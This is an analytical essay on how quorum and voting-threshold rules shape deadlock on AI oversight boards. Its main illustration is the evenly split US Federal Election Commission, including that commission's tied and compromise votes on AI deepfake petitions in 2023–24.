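# Designing AI oversight bodies that can still act when members are evenly split

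## How voting rules decide what happens when members split

AI oversight bodies are groups with authority to test, license, restrict or give advice on AI systems. They include government commissions, expert committees, and boards inside the companies that build the systems. A legislature that gives a decision to a group instead of a single official usually wants people with different knowledge and loyalties to argue before anyone acts. In *Commission Quorums*, a study of 76 US federal commissions, Bednar and Phillips (2026) trace this reasoning in the US to the Progressive Era, when Congress hoped that deliberation among several experts, at some distance from party politics, would lead to better decisions. But a group can fail to decide, so its founders have to plan for that.

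Suppose a six-member board must decide whether a developer may release a new AI model, and it splits three to three. The result depends on the *default outcome*, which is what the law prescribes if the body reaches no decision. A tie blocks the release if the developer needs the board's approval, but allows it if the developer may go ahead unless the board forbids it.

### A tie, a missing quorum and a veto

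A vote ends in *deadlock* when enough members take part but no side reaches the number of votes needed to decide. The simplest case is a *tie*, where members split evenly, but an uneven vote can also deadlock. For example, a 3–2 vote is deadlocked if the law requires four votes and one member of a six-member body is absent.

A *quorum* is the minimum number of members who must take part before a body can lawfully decide anything. Suppose the release board has a quorum of four, but two seats are vacant and one member is ill. Even if the three remaining members agree about the model, they cannot approve or refuse it.

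Many technical standards committees decide by *consensus*, which means agreement without sustained opposition, not necessarily unanimity. On a release board that used this rule, one persistent objector could hold up a release that five other members favoured. The objector would have something close to a veto, even though the board was neither evenly split nor short of members.

These problems can all be called gridlock, but they need different remedies. A *casting vote*, an extra vote that lets the chair break a tie, would end the 3–3 split. It would not help three members act where the law requires four, and it would do little about a lone objector on a committee that does not decide by counting votes.

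### Who must be present, and how many must agree

Quorum rules exist because absences distort votes. Bednar and Phillips imagine five commissioners, three of whom prefer option A and two option B. If everyone attends, A wins. If both supporters of B attend but only one supporter of A does, B wins 2–1 even though most of the commission prefers A. Absences can also leave out a point of view altogether. The US board that writes accessibility standards reserves seats for people with disabilities, and if those members are absent, it may overlook the experience that Congress wanted represented. Requiring every member to be present would remove both dangers, but the two supporters of B could then stop all business by staying home.

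The usual compromise is a quorum of more than half the members. This still allows the 2–1 result, because three of five members make a quorum. A *voting threshold*, the number or share of votes a proposal needs to pass, prevents that result if it is counted from all the seats on the body. Drafters can also count it from the members currently serving, or only from those who vote. The choice makes no difference when every seat is filled and everyone votes, but it can decide the outcome when seats are empty or members are absent, as the figures for a six-seat board show.

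| Situation on a six-seat board | Majority of all seats | Majority of serving members | Majority of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six serve, six vote | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Six serve, four vote | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Four serve, four vote | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Two American regulators show the difference between requiring a majority of all members and requiring a majority of those present. The National Indian Gaming Commission has three seats and needs two votes for any action, so everything it does has the support of a majority of the full commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five seats and a quorum of three, and it acts by a majority of the members present. When only three commissioners attend, two can act for the whole commission.

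A rule that requires a fixed number of votes also works as a quorum. The Election Assistance Commission has no quorum rule, but its statute requires three votes to approve any action, so two members cannot act even when they agree.

### The common-law defaults and the *Flotill* case

Statutes often omit quorum and voting rules. Bednar and Phillips found that Congress had written a quorum rule for 41 of the 76 commissions they studied and a voting rule for only 22. Judges developed a common law of quorums to fill such gaps, drawing on disputes over legislatures, town councils and private companies. By default, a majority of the members is a quorum, and a majority of that quorum can act for the body. Two members can therefore decide for a five-seat body when three attend, and three can decide for a nine-seat body when five attend.

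The leading American case is *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967), which concerned the Federal Trade Commission, the agency for competition and consumer protection. All five commissioners heard argument on two charges against the company. Two retired before the decision, and the one replacement declined to take part, having missed the argument. The remaining three were unanimous on one charge and split 2–1 on the other, and the Commission issued an order on both. A federal court of appeals said that "Two of five is too few" and enforced only the unanimous part.

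The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brennan wrote that the court of appeals had the common-law rule backwards, and that where a statute contains no voting rule, a body "is justified in adhering to" the default. The lower court had doubted that Congress would create a politically balanced commission of five and then let two members act for it. Brennan answered that nearly all federal regulators had the same structure but their voting rules varied widely, so balance did not imply any particular threshold. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, could act by a majority of its quorum, while the Federal Maritime Commission needed a unanimous quorum.

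Brennan added that Congress had implicitly consented to the practice by leaving it alone for more than fifty years. This argument is weaker than it looks, because he conceded in a footnote that the Commission first officially acknowledged its two-to-one decisions only in 1963. His evidence of consent was therefore largely that Congress, like everyone else, could see the long vacancies.

The ruling is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The quorum of three came from the Federal Trade Commission's own 1915 rule, which nobody in the case challenged, and the Court permitted the common-law threshold without requiring it. The agency later used that latitude in *Quorums* (2005), which redefined its quorum as a majority of the sitting commissioners who have not recused themselves (stood aside) from the matter, and kept the rule that a majority of participants decides. If two of five commissioners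 recuse themselves, two of the remaining three now make a quorum and can bind the agency if they agree.

*Flotill* left open whether a quorum is a majority of all seats or only of the members in office, and legal treatises differ on the answer. This matters a good deal for depleted bodies. If a nine-seat body has five members in office, the first rule requires all five to attend and the second requires only three. Company law has consistently counted empty seats, but as Bednar and Phillips point out, company directors can usually fill a vacancy themselves. Federal commissioners have to wait for the President and the Senate to fill one.

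### How often an even board ties

Six members who each vote yes or no can produce 2⁶ = 64 patterns of votes. If each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, and none influences another, all 64 are equally likely. There are 20 ways to choose three yes voters from six members, so the board ties in 20 of the 64 patterns, or 31% of the time. Four or more members vote yes in 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 patterns, or 34%, and the remaining 22 are defeats. A board of four ties in 6 of 16 patterns, or 38%. Larger boards with an even number of members tie less often, but the rate falls slowly, and a board of ten still ties about a quarter of the time.

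Vacancies change the chance of approval, and the size of the change depends on whether the threshold is based on all seats or only on the members voting. If approval always requires four votes, a majority of all six seats, the chance falls from 34% with six members voting to 19% with five (6 of 32 possible vote patterns) and 6% with four, who must all agree. If approval instead requires a majority of those voting, the chance is 50% with five voting and 31% with four. An odd number of voters rules out a tie, but it does not make approval easier under a fixed threshold.

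The number of seats is a poor guide to the risk of deadlock unless you know how the members line up. If each of six members independently has a 90% chance of voting yes, the board ties in about 1.5% of votes. Most routine business presumably looks like that. But if the board has two equal blocs whose members always vote together, every contested vote ties. The 31% tie rate for coin-toss voting can therefore be far too low for a board with equal party representation.

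### Why anyone would choose a rule that blocks

Requiring more votes to act makes a body less likely to act wrongly but more likely to fail to act when it should. This happens, for example, when six members judge whether a model is safe enough to release and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

| Yes votes needed for release | Chance of approving an unsafe model | Chance of failing to approve a safe one |
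|---|---|---|
| 3 (a tie approves) | 26% | 7% |
| 4 | 7% | 26% |
| 5 | 1% | 58% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 88% |

Changing whether a tie approves or refuses a model swaps the two error rates. Moving from four votes to five removes most of the wrongful approvals but more than doubles the share of safe models that the board holds back. When safe and unsafe models come before the board equally often, the stricter rule is better only if releasing an unsafe model does more than about five times the harm of withholding a safe one. Moving from five votes to six requires a ratio of about thirty. Someone who fears a catastrophe from advanced AI might well accept either ratio, but both look absurdly high for a faulty customer-service chatbot. If members all rely on the same flawed test report, they will make the same mistake, and a higher threshold will give much less protection than the figures in the table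 imply.

The classic account of this trade-off concerns conflicting interests more than mistaken judgements. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what voting rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing which issues would arise. They distinguished two costs that depend on *k*, the number of people who must agree. *External costs*, C(*k*), are the harms a person expects from decisions that others take against that person's interest. They fall as *k* rises and reach zero at unanimity, because anyone can then veto a harmful decision. *Decision-making costs*, D(*k*), are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with *k*. The best rule minimises C(*k*) + D(*k*).

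The second curve steepens near unanimity because each member gains by holding out when a proposal needs every vote. When it needs only some of them, its supporters can turn to somebody else if a member asks too much. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, gives the example of towns where objections from a fifth of the neighbouring owners can stop a change in permitted land use. Winning over four-fifths of the neighbours is far easier than winning over all of them. A dictator would minimise decision-making costs, and the reason to reject one is the external cost.

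Different decisions deserve different thresholds. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on something near unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or other basic rights, and to accept easier rules for ordinary public business. They saw nothing special about a threshold of one half. They also did not want to give everyone a veto over everything. Critics have attributed that view to Buchanan, but The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) rejects it as a misreading. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat unanimity as the ideal only if agreement costs nothing.

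Their model fits an oversight board imperfectly because it assumes that members vote on their own behalf. Six officials who rule on an AI model decide for a developer and for millions of users, none of whom has a vote, and even a unanimous board can seriously harm them. A stricter threshold protects the public only to the extent that some member is willing to represent its interests.

Rae (1975) raised a more basic objection in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*. He argued that universal consent is logically unattainable, because somebody has to live under the existing state of affairs whether or not they agreed to it. In his example, a right of veto would entitle a man to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while a neighbour's sick child went hungry. He cited the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, for whom "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government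 action". Buchanan and Tullock had a partial answer, since they counted the bargains nobody manages to strike among the costs of decision-making, but a high threshold still favours whoever is content with the default outcome. That is the cautious side when the vote is on licensing a new model, and the developer when it is on recalling a model already in use.

Buchanan and Tullock also assumed that people cannot foresee which side of future votes they will be on, and they admitted that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into predictable coalitions, one of them clearly dominant. Two equal and disciplined parties cause a different problem, which their account of hold-outs explains. On a six-member board that needs four votes to act, such as the US Federal Election Commission, a bloc of three must get its fourth vote from the opposing bloc, and if that bloc stands together,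 no one else can supply it. The four-vote rule looks like a bare majority, but in practice it requires both parties to consent, with the bargaining costs of unanimity.

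## Equal numbers from each party: the Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on how candidates, parties and outside groups raise and spend money in US federal elections. It also writes detailed rules and advises campaigns on what the law allows. No party may hold more than three of its six seats, and it needs four votes to do almost anything important. It opened in 1975, so it offers a long record of what happens when two rival parties share control of a regulator equally. The commission fell below four members on 1 May 2025 and was still idle a year later, as NOTUS reported in *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026).

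### Why Congress wanted six seats and four votes

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. Members of Congress both write campaign finance law and have to obey it, as Garrett (2015) notes in *The Federal Election Commission*, a report for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress. A party that controlled the new agency could have investigated the other party's candidates in the middle of a campaign, so Congress gave neither party control. Scott Thomas, a former commissioner, and his assistant Jeffrey Bowman wrote in 2000 that Congress wanted formal action "only on the affirmative vote of a mixed majority".

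*Dysfunction at the FEC* (Attkisson, 2020) includes a less flattering story from an interview with a reform advocate named McGehee. According to McGehee, the Republican leader Hugh Scott proposed five members, and Wayne Hays, a powerful House Democrat, replied, "I'm going to make it three and three so it has to tie." This is a critic's second-hand account from more than forty years later, so it deserves some caution. The design could have won votes both from legislators who feared a partisan prosecutor and from those who wanted no prosecutor at all.

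At first the President and the leaders of the two chambers of Congress each appointed two commissioners. The Supreme Court struck that down in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), and since then the President has nominated all six and the Senate has confirmed them. Party leaders in Congress still usually choose the candidates, according to a Brennan Center analysis quoted by Accountable.US (2023). The statute only caps each party's share, but the seats have normally been split three and three, sometimes with an independent in a Democratic seat.

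### One complaint, from filing to closure

In October 2010 the FEC received a complaint about the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a nonprofit group that had been running political advertisements. *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (Ravel, 2017) describes what followed. Ann Ravel was a commissioner who voted for action against the group and lost. Her account is openly partisan about the outcome, but the votes are on the public record.

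A complainant must swear to the complaint before a notary. The commission's nonpartisan lawyers, the Office of General Counsel (OGC), notify the accused within five days and allow at least fifteen days for a reply. They then compare the complaint with the reply and recommend what to do. In this case, they asked commissioners to find "reason to believe" (RTB) that the group had broken the law by failing to report its spending on the advertisements, include proper disclaimers, and register as a political committee, a status that would have required it to disclose its donors.

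A finding of "reason to believe" only lets the lawyers start gathering facts, or open settlement talks if the facts are already clear, but it still takes four votes. The commissioners agreed unanimously to look into the unreported spending and deadlocked on the other two points. Investigators then found that the group had put at least 85% of its 2010 spending, or $4.77 million, into advertisements, although it had told the tax authorities that it had no plans to spend money on influencing elections. The lawyers recommended action again, and the commission split 3–3. It split the same way on a motion to open settlement talks, which would have covered the missing spending reports that every commissioner had agreed to investigate. The case closed in 2015 without a penalty.

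A case that goes through every stage needs four votes to find "reason to believe", four to find "probable cause", and four to accept a settlement or file a lawsuit. If a commission found four votes 80% of the time at each stage, independently, only about half its cases (0.8³ = 51%) would get through. Real votes are not independent, because mostly the same people vote at each stage, but late splits do happen. *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* (Garrett 2009) describes two. One threw out a settlement the accused group had already signed, and the other forced the commission to return a penalty cheque to a former congressional candidate's campaign. The Republican commissioners thought the second case showed fussy reporting rules catching an inexperienced candidate.

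Moore (2025) explains that a tied motion fails, but the case stays open until the commissioners vote separately to close it. Usually at least four of them vote to do so. In 2021 the Democrats stopped voting to close these cases, hoping that complainants would sue the commission for failing to act. Dara Lindenbaum, a Democrat who joined in 2022, soon provided the fourth vote to close the stalled cases, according to *A Democrat, Siding With the G.O.P., Is Removing Limits on Political Cash*, a New York Times article reprinted by Portside.

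### How often the commission deadlocks

Published deadlock rates for the FEC range from under 1% to 64%. A real rise in deadlocks explains part of this range, and much of the rest comes from differences in what people counted.

Garrett's 2009 study covered the year from July 2008 and counted uneven deadlocks as well as ties. Of 183 full enforcement cases, which the FEC calls "matters under review", 24 contained a deadlock. None of the 224 smaller matters did, and 162 of those were routine fines for late filing. The deadlock rate was therefore 13% for full cases and 6% for all enforcement matters. Five of 29 requests for legal advice deadlocked at least in part. None of the four votes on new rules did, but Garrett warned that harder proposals may never have reached a vote. *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, by Holman and Winchester, covers a longer period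 and reports 55 splits in 238 rulemaking votes between 2003 and 2019.

Garrett compared his 13% with the finding of the political scientist Michael Franz that fewer than 4% of enforcement cases deadlocked between 1996 and 2004. For 2014, Garrett put the rate at 24%. Ravel applied the same test to every year from 2006 to 2016 and found a steep increase. She also counted individual votes, excluding those that only closed a file. In a separate count, she found that the share of cases that ended because of a deadlock rose from zero in 2006 to 12.5% in 2016. Ravel had an interest in showing decline, but figures from the CRS, which had no stake in the dispute, suggest the same trend.

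Ravel's Republican colleagues answered that 86% of the commission's 394 votes in 2016 up to September showed bipartisan agreement. Ravel examined those votes and found that twenty approved the minutes of earlier meetings, dozens dealt with promotions and salaries, and more than fifty concerned fines set by a fixed schedule. The 86% figure shows that the commission could run its office, but it is weak evidence of how the commission handled disputed cases.

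The Republicans had a better argument about later figures. Congress asked how many cases discussed in closed session between April 2019 and April 2023 had included a split vote, and the answer was 289 of 451. Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, in *Supplemental Responses*, objected that commissioners often put forward motions they expect to lose, to record a first preference or to test support. They also pointed out that the count left out 168 easier cases, on which at least four commissioners had agreed by voting without a meeting. In a case about the conservative group Turning Point Action, recorded in the FEC's *Cases Closed in FY 2024 in which OGC recommended RTB* (2025), commissioners rejected an investigation 5–1, split 3–3 on a finding, and later accepted a settlement 6–0. A count of cases with any split vote would include this one, even though it ended in a unanimous settlement. Ravel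 would add that commissioners who want a tougher result sometimes settle for a milder one because they know they lack a fourth vote.

Looking only at cases where the staff recommended an investigation avoids some of these problems. The FEC's *Cases Closed in 2022 with OGC Recommendations to Investigate* (2025) and its companion list for 2021 contain 94 such cases. The commission approved 39 investigations and rejected five by four or more votes. The other 50 failed because neither side had four votes.

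| What was counted | Period | Share deadlocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enforcement cases | 1996–2004 | under 4% | Franz |
| Full cases with at least one deadlock | 2008–09 | 13% | Garrett |
| Full cases with at least one deadlock | 2014 | 24% | Garrett |
| Full cases with at least one deadlock | 2006, then 2016 | 4%, then 37.5% | Ravel |
| Votes in full cases, except votes to close | 2006, then 2016 | 3%, then 30% | Ravel |
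| Cases discussed in closed session, at least one deadlock | 2019–23 | 64% | Cooksey and colleagues |
| The same cases, all votes deadlocked except to close | 2019–23 | 14% | Cooksey and colleagues |
| The same, plus cases settled without a meeting, at least one deadlock | 2019–23 | 47% | Cooksey and colleagues |
| Investigations that staff recommended | closed 2021–22 | 53% | FEC |

The last figure is rough, because several complaints can concern the same conduct (four of the 50 splits were about the National Rifle Association) and the lists date cases by when they closed. An approved investigation often runs for two years, while a blocked case can close soon after the vote, so the lists mix approvals by earlier commissioners with refusals by later ones. Even so, splits over whether to investigate were clearly normal in these years, despite the 86% agreement rate.

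### When a tie works as permission

A campaign that wants to try something new can ask the FEC for an *advisory opinion*, a formal answer on whether its plan is lawful. If four commissioners approve an opinion, the requester gains legal protection for following it. If they split 3–3, the FEC issues no opinion. When John Kerry requested an opinion in 2009, commissioners saw that no draft could win four votes, so they did not vote on the substance. They voted 5–0 to send a letter explaining that they could not agree.

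The requester still learns something useful from a tie. If three commissioners supported a draft that called the plan lawful, only three remain who might vote to punish the requester later, and punishment takes four votes. Anthony Herman, a former FEC general counsel, wrote on a blog of the law firm Covington that a tie is "nearly as good as a win" and that all but the most cautious clients should treat a 3–3 split as a licence to go ahead.

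Two federal courts took the risk of later enforcement more seriously than Herman did. They let groups challenge FEC rules after a tied vote on an advisory opinion, reasoning that a commissioner might change their mind or be replaced before the five-year limit on enforcement ran out. Herman thought this unrealistic because it would be grossly unfair to punish someone who had asked first and described the plan openly. He is probably right that enforcement is unlikely, but this protection depends on predicting how particular commissioners will vote, and it covers only civil enforcement by the FEC. The Justice Department can prosecute criminal violations without four votes from the commission.

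Ties of this kind favour commissioners who read the law narrowly, because they need only three votes to make their reading safe to rely on, while those who read it broadly need four to enforce theirs. A New York Times report that Ravel quotes called the result "a rapidly expanding universe of unofficial law". Campaign lawyers learn which restrictions three commissioners will not enforce and advise their clients accordingly. Garrett found that some lawyers still regard a tied question as open, but that uncertainty does little to restrain anyone when there is no prospect of a penalty.

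### The case for a shared veto

Defenders of the four-vote rule accept that it blocks action. "Congress set this place up to gridlock," the Republican commissioner Lee Goodman told The New York Times. House Republicans took a similar position at a 2023 hearing, which Roll Call covered under the headline *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023). Their argument is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge.

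The target of an FEC investigation has to hire lawyers and hand over records, perhaps for years, whether or not it did anything wrong. Of the 39 approved investigations in the FEC's lists for 2021 and 2022, only ten ended in a settlement, and the other 29 ended with no penalty. Those 29 included inquiries involving the Republican governors Scott Walker (385 days) and John Kasich (701 days), and one into the Democratic National Committee (341 days). If a bare majority made up of one party's members could open such inquiries, that party could burden its opponents heavily without proving a violation. The four-vote rule means that at least one person from outside the party must think the inquiry worthwhile.

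Some of those 29 closures prove less than they seem to, because an investigation that ends in a split has not cleared anyone. The watchdog group CREW filed a complaint in August 2018 against Freedom Vote, a nonprofit, and the commission voted 4–0 to investigate. After 770 days it closed the case because commissioners split over what to do next. When a court sent the case back for a proper explanation, commissioners deadlocked again in March 2025, as CREW's *Motion for an Order Declaring That Defendant Has Failed to Conform* (2025) recounts.

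The rule can also, as its supporters promise, restrain commissioners who want to go further than their own lawyers advise. In four of the cases that deadlocked in 2008–09, two of them about Wal-Mart, the staff recommended against further action, the Republicans agreed, and the Democrats voted to continue.

They can also point to a good deal of agreement. In 77 cases closed in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, staff wanted to open early settlement talks, and commissioners approved 56 of these requests, or 73%, according to the FEC's *Responses to Questions from the Minority Members* (2025). Covington's *FEC Year in Review 2024* (2025) describes agreement that year on the use of campaign funds and on modernising the rules, but continued deadlock over the evidence needed to start an investigation.

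According to the same FEC answers, staff recommended 45 investigations in cases closed during those two years, and commissioners approved ten, or 22%. Early settlement talks tend to suit cases whose facts are already clear from public filings, while investigations are for cases in which somebody may have hidden the facts. The commission can therefore agree to penalise a committee that left a payment off its report but fail to investigate who was behind a company set up to disguise a donor. Treating every settlement as evidence that the commission works well gives the most weight to its easiest cases.

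The veto also does not appear to have mainly protected each party from the other in the split votes listed for 2021 and 2022. If it had, commissioners would have blocked inquiries into their own party. Instead, the three Republicans voted against investigating the Democratic National Committee, Senator Bill Nelson's campaign, the Nebraska Democratic Party and a group called Justice Democrats. The commissioners in the Democratic seats voted to investigate all of them, along with many Republicans. Most of these splits were between people who wanted the law enforced more broadly and people who thought it already reached too far, which is a reasonable disagreement but not the partisan prosecution that Congress designed the rule to prevent.

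Cases about Donald Trump are harder to interpret so charitably. The FEC closed eight involving him, his committees or his family between June 2023 and February 2025. Its lawyers recommended finding reason to believe a violation had occurred in six, but the commission made no such finding. Commissioners also rejected staff recommendations against Joe Biden's campaign in two cases closed in fiscal 2024, but unanimously. Because the facts differ, these cases cannot prove favouritism, but they show that when a party's leader is the respondent, the public cannot tell whether commissioners who use the veto are being cautious or protecting their leader.

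Defenders can still argue that the rule may do most of its good by deterring abuse, which voting records cannot test. If one party could win control of the commission, its leaders might appoint more aggressive commissioners and bring cases that nobody now attempts. The FEC has never worked that way, so the size of the danger is a matter of judgement. It seems serious to partisans on either side and remote to people who trust courts to throw out bad cases.

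### Whether the seats or the members cause the deadlock

Caroline Hunter, a former Republican commissioner, attributed the stalemates to the commission's bipartisan structure. But her Democratic colleague Ellen Weintraub and another former Republican commissioner, Trevor Potter, blamed some Republicans' lack of interest in applying the law, as reported in The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*. Weintraub had complained to Congress in 2019 about colleagues with an ideological objection to the law and to the agency itself, according to NationofChange's *Federal Election Commission lays bare internal conflicts and challenges* (2019).

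The FEC's structure alone cannot explain the rise in deadlocks, because it had six seats and a four-vote rule both when under 4% of cases deadlocked and when more than 37% did. It had a reputation for paralysis even when few votes deadlocked. In 2006, a former general counsel of another regulator wrote in The Washington Times that Congress had hoped for a paralysed FEC and got one "in spades", but by Ravel's count only 3% of substantive enforcement votes deadlocked that year.

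Many observers date the change to 2008, when Donald McGahn joined and, according to The New York Times, imposed discipline on the Republican bloc. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, traces the strategy to Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate. An NBC News analysis that Ravel cites found that in cases closed since 2015, the Republicans voted together 98% of the time on whether to investigate, and the other three commissioners did so 87% of the time. The cases may also have become harder, because nonprofit groups were spending more on elections and the law was unclear about when they had to register as political committees. That question was behind several of the 2008–09 deadlocks.

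Some earlier commissioners agreed under even tougher conditions. For about eighteen months before September 2019, only four people sat on the commission, two of them Republicans, so each had a veto. Of the 39 investigations in the 2021 and 2022 lists, 28 began with a 4–0 vote by those four. The lists leave out most of the cases the four refused, so they can't be used to calculate an approval rate. But the votes show that a body can open investigations even when every member has a veto.

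Deadlocks became less common after Lindenbaum took a Democratic seat in 2022 and often voted with the Republicans. In fiscal 2024 the FEC closed 27 cases in which the staff had recommended an investigation. Eight failed on a split vote, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Four or more commissioners voted down 13, and in seven of those Lindenbaum joined the three Republicans against the other two Democrats. The commission had approved the other six of the 27 before she arrived. She also supplied the fourth vote for decisions that loosened the law, including one that let candidates coordinate door-to-door canvassing with super PACs, groups that can raise unlimited sums. Lindenbaum said she was following the law as written. Her votes left supporters of strict rules worse off than deadlock had, because the four-vote requirement had also been blocking deregulation.

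Because the commission is split equally, appointments largely determine how often it ties and what it does when it does not. A party leader who wants little enforcement needs three reliable commissioners, while one who wants more needs three and a defector from the other side. An evenly divided board can work well for decades if both parties choose people willing to compromise, but nothing in its design makes them keep doing so. An even split can also disrupt ordinary administration. The commission has had no permanent general counsel since July 2013, and a recruitment effort in 2023 ended without an appointment.

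Reformers who blame the members have tried to change who gets chosen. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) proposes a nonpartisan panel of experts to suggest commissioners. The panel would work only if presidents and Senate leaders, whose choices produced the present trouble, followed its suggestions. The group also proposes giving the general counsel's office more freedom to investigate, which relies less on these politicians' goodwill. If the lawyers could open an inquiry themselves, a 3–3 split would no longer block an investigation, though a penalty would still take four votes.

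## What evenly divided commissions did with new technology

When campaigns start using a new technology, election commissioners must agree on whether existing rules apply to it before they can enforce them. The FEC faced that question in 2023 over *deepfakes*, realistic video or audio made with AI. It had already spent more than a decade on a similar question about internet advertising.

### Two petitions about deepfakes

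US election law bars candidates and their staff from pretending to speak for a rival candidate or party in a way that damages the rival, and it bars anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. In May 2023 Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to confirm that this law covers deliberately deceptive deepfakes, such as a fake video of an opponent taking a bribe.

The first vote concerned only whether to publish the petition and invite comments. In *REG 2023-01 (Use of AI in Campaign Ads)*, the commission's lawyers, Stevenson, Stipanovic and colleagues (2023), found that the petition met the formal requirements and drafted a notice that left its merits for later. On 22 June the three Democrats voted to publish and the three Republicans voted against. The meeting lasted ten minutes, according to the FEC's *Minutes of an Open Meeting* (2023).

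The Republicans objected that the petition contained a technical omission. One of them, Allen Dickerson, also argued that the commission had no power to make such a rule. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* reported that Dara Lindenbaum, the Democratic chair, also doubted that the commission had this power, but voted to publish the petition because the comments might help the commission or Congress.

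Public Citizen filed a second petition on 13 July, this time proposing wording for an existing regulation. On 10 August the commission voted 6–0 to invite comments. Dickerson accepted that the new petition met the formal requirements but still doubted that the commission could make the rule, according to Roll Call's *Effort to regulate 'deepfake' political ads moves forward*.

### What counts as posing as someone else

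More than 2,000 comments arrived, and many addressed what the law means by impersonation. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* describes a dispute over AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, which Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared. Public Citizen cited the images as a reason to make a rule. The Republican National Committee answered that the images were lawful because the DeSantis campaign had not claimed to speak for Trump.

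Past cases give the Republicans' reading a good deal of support. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition* contrasts two of them. In 2000 a Republican campaign in California sent a letter attacking its Democratic opponent on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats, and the commission found reason to believe the campaign had broken the law. In a 2014 case, the commission found no violation in a website that damaged a candidate, because the site did not pretend to come from that candidate. On this view, the law forbids lying about who is speaking, and a fake video of an opponent's confession is closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

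But a deepfake fits awkwardly into this distinction. A recording in a candidate's cloned voice does, in a sense, pretend to come from that candidate, even if a disclaimer names the campaign that paid for it. Dickerson's own remarks show that the point was unsettled. In August 2023 Dickerson said that posting a doctored document with intent to deceive "would already violate our statute". A year later Dickerson signed a draft arguing that fabricating a rival's statements is generally lawful if the advertisement correctly identifies its source. Both statements can be true only if a disclaimer can make a fabrication lawful, and a rule explaining when it does would have helped campaigns.

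Cooksey also objected that the commission had no technical expertise in AI and had not yet handled an enforcement case or a request for advice about it. He argued that a rule aimed at deceptive AI content would restrict political speech based on what it said, so courts would review it strictly. The rule would also miss the many advertisements by outside groups, because the relevant ban covers only candidates and their agents. Public Citizen conceded this last point but thought a limited rule was better than none.

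Cooksey also noted that careful viewers could still spot many deepfakes. That was a poor reason to wait, because the petition Cooksey took the point from also predicted that the flaws would disappear as the technology improved. The argument about legal authority did not depend on how good the fakes were.

### The compromise of September 2024

In August 2024 the three Republicans proposed to reject the petition. They argued first and foremost that the commission lacked the authority to make the rule (Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, 2024, *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*). The commission postponed the matter at two meetings. Then two Democrats, Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, and two Republicans, Dickerson and Trey Trainor, sponsored a milder refusal and an *interpretive rule*, a non-binding explanation of how an agency reads existing law.

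The commission voted on 19 September. Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, report a 3–1 vote against making a rule, with two abstentions, followed by 5–1 votes for each of the compromise documents. Both writers work for a law firm that had filed comments questioning the commission's authority. They treat the 3–1 vote as the decision not to make a rule, but three votes are not enough to decide such a matter at the FEC. The 3–1 vote was presumably a failed vote on the Republicans' draft.

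In its published refusal, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the FEC describes the law as "technology neutral" and promises to apply it case by case. It does not claim that it lacks authority. The interpretive rule likewise confirms that the ban covers impersonation by any means, including AI and forged signatures. Neither document settles whether a candidate breaks the law by publishing a deepfake of an opponent, the question Public Citizen most wanted answered.

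In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024), the two commissioners defended the outcome as a small bipartisan step and looked to Congress and the states to do more. More than a dozen states had already passed laws on AI in campaign advertising that year. Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes* reported that Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the position "compromised".

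### How much the tie mattered

The tie of June 2023 accounts for little of the lost time. It held up the request for comments by seven weeks, out of the seventy between the first petition and the final vote. The longest delay came after the unanimous vote, in the eleven months between the end of the comment period and the decision. Ellen Weintraub, the one Democrat who still supported the petition, argued that a quicker commission could have had a rule in place before the November 2024 election, and she may be right.

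A different voting rule would not have produced the regulation either. If the chair had held a casting vote in June 2023, Lindenbaum would have used it to publish the first petition. But by September 2024 only Weintraub backed the proposal, so it would have failed even under a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service judged from the discussion that most commissioners thought they lacked the authority for broader rules on AI (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*, 2024). Some Democrats might have backed a rule if they had seen a realistic chance of a fourth vote, but Lindenbaum had voiced doubts about the law from the start.

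The four-vote requirement probably had more influence on the wording of the refusal. Three commissioners wanted to put on record that the law gave them no power to make the rule, but they could get the necessary fourth vote only for a text that left the question open. A future commission can therefore still decide that the law covers some deepfakes of opponents. The promise to proceed case by case had little effect in the short run, because the commission fell below four members seven months later and could no longer decide cases.

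### Eleven years on small online advertisements

Ties did more harm in the dispute over online advertising. From 2006 the FEC required *disclaimers*, statements of who paid, on many political advertisements placed for a fee on another person's website. It exempted small items such as bumper stickers, and media such as skywriting where a disclaimer would be impractical. Nobody had settled whether a tiny online advertisement was more like a bumper sticker or a newspaper notice.

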